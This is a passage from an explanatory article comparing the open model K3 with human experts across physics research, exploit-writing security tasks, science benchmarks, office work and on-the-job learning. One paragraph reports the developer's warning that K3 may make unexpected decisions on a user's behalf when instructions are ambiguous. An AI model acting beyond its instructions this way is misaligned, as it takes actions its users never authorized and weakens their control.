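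In one demonstration, K3 took about two hours to reproduce known relationships between properties of very dense stars. Moonshot AI says this would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks, which at 40 hours a week would make K3 20 to 40 times as fast. K3 compared more than 20 papers, wrote over 3,000 lines of code, tested more than 300 descriptions of dense matter and found inconsistencies in published formulas. The demonstration is weak evidence about K3's ability to make discoveries, because Moonshot AI chose the example and the main result was already known.

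K3 compares less well with people in computer security. Moonshot AI tested K3 on 36 tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack. People can solve all of them, and experts would need about 15 hours per task on average. K3 solved 14. It did worst on attacks against the core of an operating system, where it failed at least three quarters of the tasks. Neurohive reports that in a separate 41-task test by British and American government institutes, K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, and the best closed models did better. However, K3 discovered 16 previously unknown flaws in six software projects.

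### Where models of known size fall short

Research-level science remains the clearest weakness of open models. K3 solved 23.4% of the problems in CritPt, and Moonshot AI names this kind of reasoning as the main area for improvement. Closed models did better but still solved less than a third in July 2026. K2-Horizon had the same weakness in November. The closed models' lead could be partly due to size, since they may be larger, but they may also have better training for this kind of problem.

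K3 is also unreliable at some ordinary office work. It scored 35% on a test of spreadsheet tasks, 44% on legal research and 31% on AutomationBench, a set of 600 tasks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within about five points of K3 on all three. These results show that a model can score high on exam questions and still fail most of the tasks in a practical test. They don't include human scores, so they don't show how far the models are from a competent office worker.

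Some failures involve judgment more than knowledge. Moonshot AI warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous or a small problem comes up. The company attributes this to training that emphasized long, difficult tasks, and recommends giving K3 explicit limits. A larger network trained the same way might well behave the same.

**Learning on the job** is a more basic difference. A person who starts a new job keeps improving for months or years. K3's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so anything it learns at work has to fit in its input, which can hold about a million tokens, or roughly 800,000 words. A child hears roughly that many words in a month. When the input fills up, the model or its software must drop or summarize the earlier part.

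Summaries work well for some tasks. On BrowseComp, K3 scored 91.2% when its software condensed the record of its work after 300,000 tokens, and 90.4% when the software kept the full record. But searching for one fact requires remembering only a few findings, while a skilled trade involves thousands of small lessons that are hard to write down. The owner of an open model can train it further on such lessons in a separate training run, but networks usually need far more examples than people do. K3's published results include no test of whether a model gets better at a job over several months.

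**Physical skills** are outside the comparison. K3 can interpret images but outputs only text, and Ergo can't process images. The brain's $10^{14}$ synapses include those that control walking, balance and the use of the hands. A language model can write instructions for a robot, but a separate system, not counted in K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, has to turn them into movements.
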